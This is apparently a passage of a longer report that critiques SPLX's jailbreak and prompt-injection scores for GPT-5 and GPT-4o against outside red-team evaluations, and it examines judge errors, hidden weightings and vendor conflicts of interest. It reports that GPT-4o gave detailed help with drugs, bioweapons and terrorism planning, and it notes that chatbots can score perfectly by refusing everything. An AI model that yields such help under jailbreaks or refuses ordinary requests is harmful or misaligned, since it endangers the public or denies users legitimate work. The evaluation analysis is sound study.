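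OpenAI's staff then checked many of the grader's decisions by hand. They found enough mistakes to explain most of the small gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models, but GPT-4o was still clearly weaker. VentureBeat, which covered both halves of the exercise, reported that GPT-4o gave detailed help with making drugs, developing bioweapons and planning terrorist attacks. Both companies had relaxed some external safeguards, so these results are closest to SPLX's raw configuration. They fit SPLX's low safety score of 20.06 for raw GPT-4o, but not its description of GPT-4o as the most robust model.

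A year later, a direct comparison reversed SPLX's ranking. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 models at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. GPT-5 scored 90.21 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, and GPT-4o scored 51.35. On requests hidden in codes and ciphers, which are similar to the disguised text that SPLX had found very effective, GPT-5 scored 96.80 and GPT-4o 64.85. GPT-5 ranked first overall, although it scored 21.7 points lower on privacy than its predecessor. The privacy result supports SPLX's general warning that a more capable model is not automatically more secure.

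Promptfoo, the testing company that had found Grok 4 very weak in July, also rated GPT-5 more favorably. Promptfoo (2025) ran more than 1,600 tests and reported 77.2%, apparently the average pass rate, compared with 28.2% for Grok 4. But GPT-5 passed fewer than 38% of the tests on improvised explosives and on weapons of mass destruction, so SPLX was right that some dangerous requests got through easily.

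NIST reported an 8% compliance rate for American models under a common jailbreak. GPT-5 was one of the four American models in that evaluation, but NIST gave no separate figure for it. If the 8% is a simple average of all four, GPT-5's compliance rate was at most 32%, and it was that high only if the other three refused everything.

### Why the tests can disagree

These results can all be accurate, because the testers may not have attacked the same system. Microsoft tested the reasoning model. If SPLX used the chat model, or turned reasoning down, it could have got much worse results from something also called GPT-5. Deniz and colleagues left the providers' content filters on to test the models as users encounter them, and a filter can block a request that the model alone would have answered. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-5 between its launch and their tests.

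The attacks and the scoring also differed. StrongREJECT applies a fixed set of tricks, while some of Probe's strategies adapt to a model's earlier replies. SPLX also penalised harmless off-topic answers, which StrongREJECT does not.

Automatic grading may have underrated GPT-5 in particular. OpenAI had trained it to give the safe part of an answer where older models would have refused outright. In the cross-tests, OpenAI found that its grader tended to make mistakes when a model redirected a request instead of refusing it outright. If SPLX's judge had the same weakness, it would have marked some of GPT-5's safe answers as failures while scoring GPT-4o's outright refusals correctly. SPLX did not publish enough answers to check this, and the one example it published was a real failure.

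On harmful requests, the evidence from Qatar is stronger than SPLX's because Deniz and colleagues released their data and scoring scripts and checked their results with a second judge. Their evidence makes SPLX's claim that GPT-4o was the more robust model doubtful as a general statement. None of these outside tests compared how well GPT-5 and GPT-4o keep to a business's assigned task, so they neither confirm nor refute SPLX's finding that GPT-4o did this better.

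## How reliable are scores from a company that sells the remedy?

No outside researcher appears to have published a critique of SPLX's scoring. CyberScoop's reporter noticed that the hardening tool had done little for Grok 4, and OpenAI responded to the GPT-5 scores by citing a different test, but neither examined how SPLX had produced its numbers. The case against the scores rests on figures in SPLX's own reports, which any reader can compare, and on research about attack tests in general.

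### One model, two scores

On 14 July 2025, SPLX gave GPT-4o a security score of 33.78 without a system prompt. On 8 August, it gave the same configuration 81.95. GPT-4o's safety score barely changed, from 18.04 to 20.06, and its business alignment score stayed at zero. SPLX did not mention the July security score in its August report or explain the 48-point difference.

Chance is an unlikely cause. Suppose 300 of the thousand attacks tested security and the scores were simple pass rates. Many would be variants of the same idea, so they would provide less information than 300 unrelated attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), by Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, gives the standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of variants per idea and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants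 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the 300 attacks are equivalent to about 88 unrelated ones. Even then, the standard error of the difference between two runs would be only about 6.5 points.

The model or the test had probably changed. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o, although a general improvement would probably have raised the safety score too. SPLX used AI to generate its test cases, so a new batch of attacks may have been easier to resist. SPLX may also have changed its judge or its risk weights, or made a mistake.

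Another possible cause is a different mix of single messages and longer conversations. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 models both ways for Cisco, which also sells AI security. Against GPT-5.4, 2.74% of single prompts succeeded, compared with 24.68% of attacks that could adapt over several turns. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the success rate was 34.74 percentage points lower in the longer conversations. Settings can matter as much. Multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. GPT-4o has no reasoning mode, so that setting cannot explain SPLX's result, but neither SPLX report lists the settings that were used.

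SPLX's claim that raw GPT-5 was less secure than raw GPT-4o holds whichever GPT-4o score is used, since GPT-5's 2.26 is far below both. Other rankings change with the choice. DeepSeek-V3.1's raw security score of 50.42 is higher than GPT-4o's July score but lower than its August one. Comparisons within one report are more reliable, especially between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which SPLX said it had put through the same test suite.

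### Gains measured on different tests

SPLX acknowledged in its DeepSeek report that it ran more kinds of test once a model had a system prompt, so a model's score can fall even when the prompt helps it resist the original attacks. For example, a raw model might block 80 of 100 jailbreaks and score 80. With a system prompt, it might block 90 of them but also face 100 attempts to extract the builder's secrets and block only 20. Its score would then fall to 55. GPT-4o's fall from 81.95 to 52.37 fits this pattern.

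Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They compare breaking the first condition to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. SPLX's comparisons of raw and prompted models have the same fault unless they are limited to the probes that ran in both configurations. Customers could make that adjustment because SPLX's platform showed the passes and failures for each probe, but readers of the blog could not. The comparison between Basic and Hardened prompts is sounder because the full set of tests can run on both.

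The number of attempts can also distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which one attack method got 392 tries at each harmful request and its rival got one. If a single try works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Some of Probe's strategies also made repeated attempts, but SPLX did not publish how many, or whether one success was enough to fail a test case. If it was, GPT-5's 2.26 might mean that a persistent attacker nearly always got through, even if most individual messages failed. That would still matter to a bank, but it would not show that the model gives in to almost any attack.

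### Mistakes by automatic judges

SPLX did not disclose who or what marked its tests, but at this scale testers usually rely on another language model. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately such judges mark answers produced under attack. They used five attack methods on four openly available models and collected 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful. StrongREJECT is the benchmark OpenAI had cited in reply to SPLX. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 answers, or 22%. Four other judges, given an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers from this collection, did little better than chance.

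These figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary testing because the collection left out every answer that the first judge had passed, including plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But false alarms can still change a ranking. In one of the study's comparisons, the attack that looked most successful became the least successful after the researchers corrected for the judge's mistakes.

It is unknown whether any error in SPLX's scores makes them too high or too low, because false alarms lower a model's safety score and missed failures raise it. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of an answer could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

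A judge can also make different errors on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge marks 80% of each model's answers correctly. On one model, it catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones, so the attacks appear to succeed 60% of the time. On the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the attacks appear to succeed 46% of the time, a 14-point gap that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

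This could have lowered GPT-5's score, since it often gave the safe part of an answer where GPT-4o refused outright. But it would be unlikely to explain the whole gap with hardened prompts, where GPT-4o scored 97.62 for safety and GPT-5 scored 51.57. If those scores were roughly pass rates and the two models were equally safe, SPLX's judge must have failed nearly half of GPT-5's safe answers. Only a very bad judge would do that, though SPLX published nothing that rules it out.

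Business alignment poses a different problem, because the judge must follow the rules of one application. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their own. Such a judge might pass a bank's chatbot that answered a harmless question about Formula 1, even though the bank had told the chatbot to discuss only finance. SPLX gave its judge a specific rule for each test, which may have reduced this problem.

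### Overall scores that do not match the categories

SPLX's documentation calls the overall figure an "Overall Average". Plain averages of GPT-5's category scores give quite different results.

| GPT-5's system prompt | Plain average of categories | SPLX's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 11 |
| Basic | 60.9 | 57 |
| Hardened | 68.6 | 55 |

Whether SPLX's own hardening tool helped GPT-5 depends on how the scores are weighted. Hardening raised the model's score by almost 8 points under a plain average but lowered it by 2 points under SPLX's weighting.

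Between the Basic and Hardened prompts, GPT-5's security score rose by 12.13 points and business alignment by 24.26, hallucination and trustworthiness stayed at 100, and safety fell by 5.58. The overall score also fell, which is possible for a weighted average of the categories only if safety counts more than twice as much as security and more than four times as much as business alignment. One set of weights that reproduces all three GPT-5 overall scores is 74% for safety, 20% for security, 6% for hallucination and trustworthiness, and 0% for business alignment. This cannot be SPLX's formula, because it gives raw GPT-4o a score of 33, while SPLX published 29. SPLX may instead have averaged the individual probes, so that categories with more probes counted for more.

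There may be a good reason to give safety the most weight, but SPLX gave none with the results. A company that cared mainly about keeping its chatbot on topic would have needed different weights and could have reached the opposite conclusion about hardening. Still, the hidden weights do not look self-serving, because a plain average would have been easier to explain and would have made SPLX's product look better.

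### Hardening against familiar attacks

SplxAI said the goal of the hardening tool was a model that resisted "the original attacks". The company then scored the result with Probe, the product that had found those attacks. A high score shows that the hardening worked against the kind of attacks Probe runs, but the model might do worse on another company's test.

SPLX could fairly reply that Probe generates its test cases with AI, so the final attacks need not have been copies of the earlier ones. Even after hardening, Kimi K2 scored only 59.52 for security, which would be odd if the tool had simply fitted each model to the test.

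Still, *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) reports that hardened system prompts remain vulnerable to attacks that change in response to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes more broadly that a defence tested only against a fixed set of attacks should not count as robust. Probe did adapt within a conversation, which makes it a harder test than a fixed list, but SPLX never reported how a hardened prompt fared against a family of attacks that the tool had not seen. Kaur recommends publishing that comparison.

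SPLX also gave little reason to trust its perfect scores. GPT-5 scored 100 for hallucination and trustworthiness with both the Basic and the Hardened prompt, but SPLX did not publish the number of tests in that category. If it ran 50 independent tests and GPT-5 passed them all, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at a 95% confidence level. With 520 tests, the upper limit would be 0.57%.

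A chatbot can also earn a perfect score by refusing every question, because it then invents no facts and never promotes a competitor, but it would be useless to a bank. Testers can check for this by counting how many ordinary requests a model refuses. XSTest, a public benchmark, includes 250 safe prompts for this purpose. SPLX's reports do not include such a count, although its sample finance prompt would have caused a chatbot to turn away some genuine clients. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the gain from hardening came from better judgement and how much from refusing more often.

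### The interest in a bad result

SPLX had a commercial reason to publish low scores for raw models and high ones for hardened models. Its GPT-5 report ends with an offer of a free scan, its DeepSeek report includes an invitation to book a demonstration, and halfway through the Grok 4 report SPLX suggests that readers talk to its sales team. SPLX did this openly, but it still had a conflict of interest.

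SPLX's unfavourable verdicts are only moderate evidence of its neutrality. It declared Kimi K2 unfit and DeepSeek-V3.1 unready even after hardening, and it published a GPT-5 table in which its own tool lowered the overall score. A company inventing flattering results would be unlikely to publish these. But SPLX also sold runtime guardrails, and its GPT-5 report used the model's remaining weaknesses to call such protection "indispensable". Almost any result could therefore help SPLX sell something.

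The usual rules for auditors only partly fit this case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that auditors of AI companies may be profit-making firms, but calls for independence, disclosure of financial ties and limits on the other services they sell. These rules mostly guard against an auditor who goes easy on a client. SPLX had the opposite incentive, because a frightening report on someone else's model could bring in customers. The limit on other services is the most relevant, because SPLX sold a remedy for the faults it found and then graded that remedy itself.

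Another point in SPLX's favour is that paying customers could inspect individual results, so a badly wrong score could embarrass the company in front of the people it most needed to convince. SPLX also published results when some developers, such as xAI, had not, and outside results were more useful than none, even from a company with a conflict of interest.

### What other testers disclosed

Other security companies have disclosed more than SPLX. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts, defined every measure, and gave a margin of error for each model's result. They warned that some of their breakdowns rested on only five attacks per model. They also said that they had tested the models without system prompts or content filters, so the results did not describe finished products. SPLX gave no such caution with its phrase "nearly unusable for enterprise". However, Conley and Chang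 treated the accuracy of their pass and fail labels as outside the report's scope. Lakera, another security vendor, added some credibility to its b3 benchmark by developing it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

The nonprofit FAR.AI uses a measure that is easier to interpret than a weighted score. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models. An attack that cost $58 to develop worked on Grok 4.5 in every field tested, while FAR.AI could not find such a weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 for less than an estimated $14,000. These estimates depend on FAR.AI's own toolkit, and a skilled attacker might spend less. FAR.AI does not sell a remedy, but it does promote a minimum standard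 for safeguards.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took more care to test repeatability and unfamiliar cases. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 public attacks designed to hijack an AI agent, picked the most effective one for each model and task on one set of cases, and measured that attack's success on another set. For attacks developed automatically, it ran the process five times and reported the spread. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark results to check that it had set the model up correctly. However, some of its samples were small, including the set of only 30 malicious hacking requests.

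SPLX's refusal to publish its scenarios was not unusual. CAISI keeps its hijacking benchmark private, and FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks. Secrecy is useful because developers can train a model to resist published attacks without making it safer in general. But SPLX could have kept its attacks private and still published the number of tests, its scoring weights and a margin of error.

Publishing more makes mistakes easier to catch, though it does not prevent them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the code for *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*, which also covers several rival models, online. The report describes Grok 4.1 Fast as last or nearly last in every test of language safety, yet in its own figures the model ranks second of five under attack, with 46.39%. GPT-5.2 came first with 54.26%, well below the 91.59% it scored on standard benchmarks.

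Poor documentation is common in this field. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* rates the reliability of AI benchmarks from 0 to 1, and its 26 entries score between 0.115 and 0.706. Developers are often no more open than SPLX was. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from leading AI companies and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and tests.
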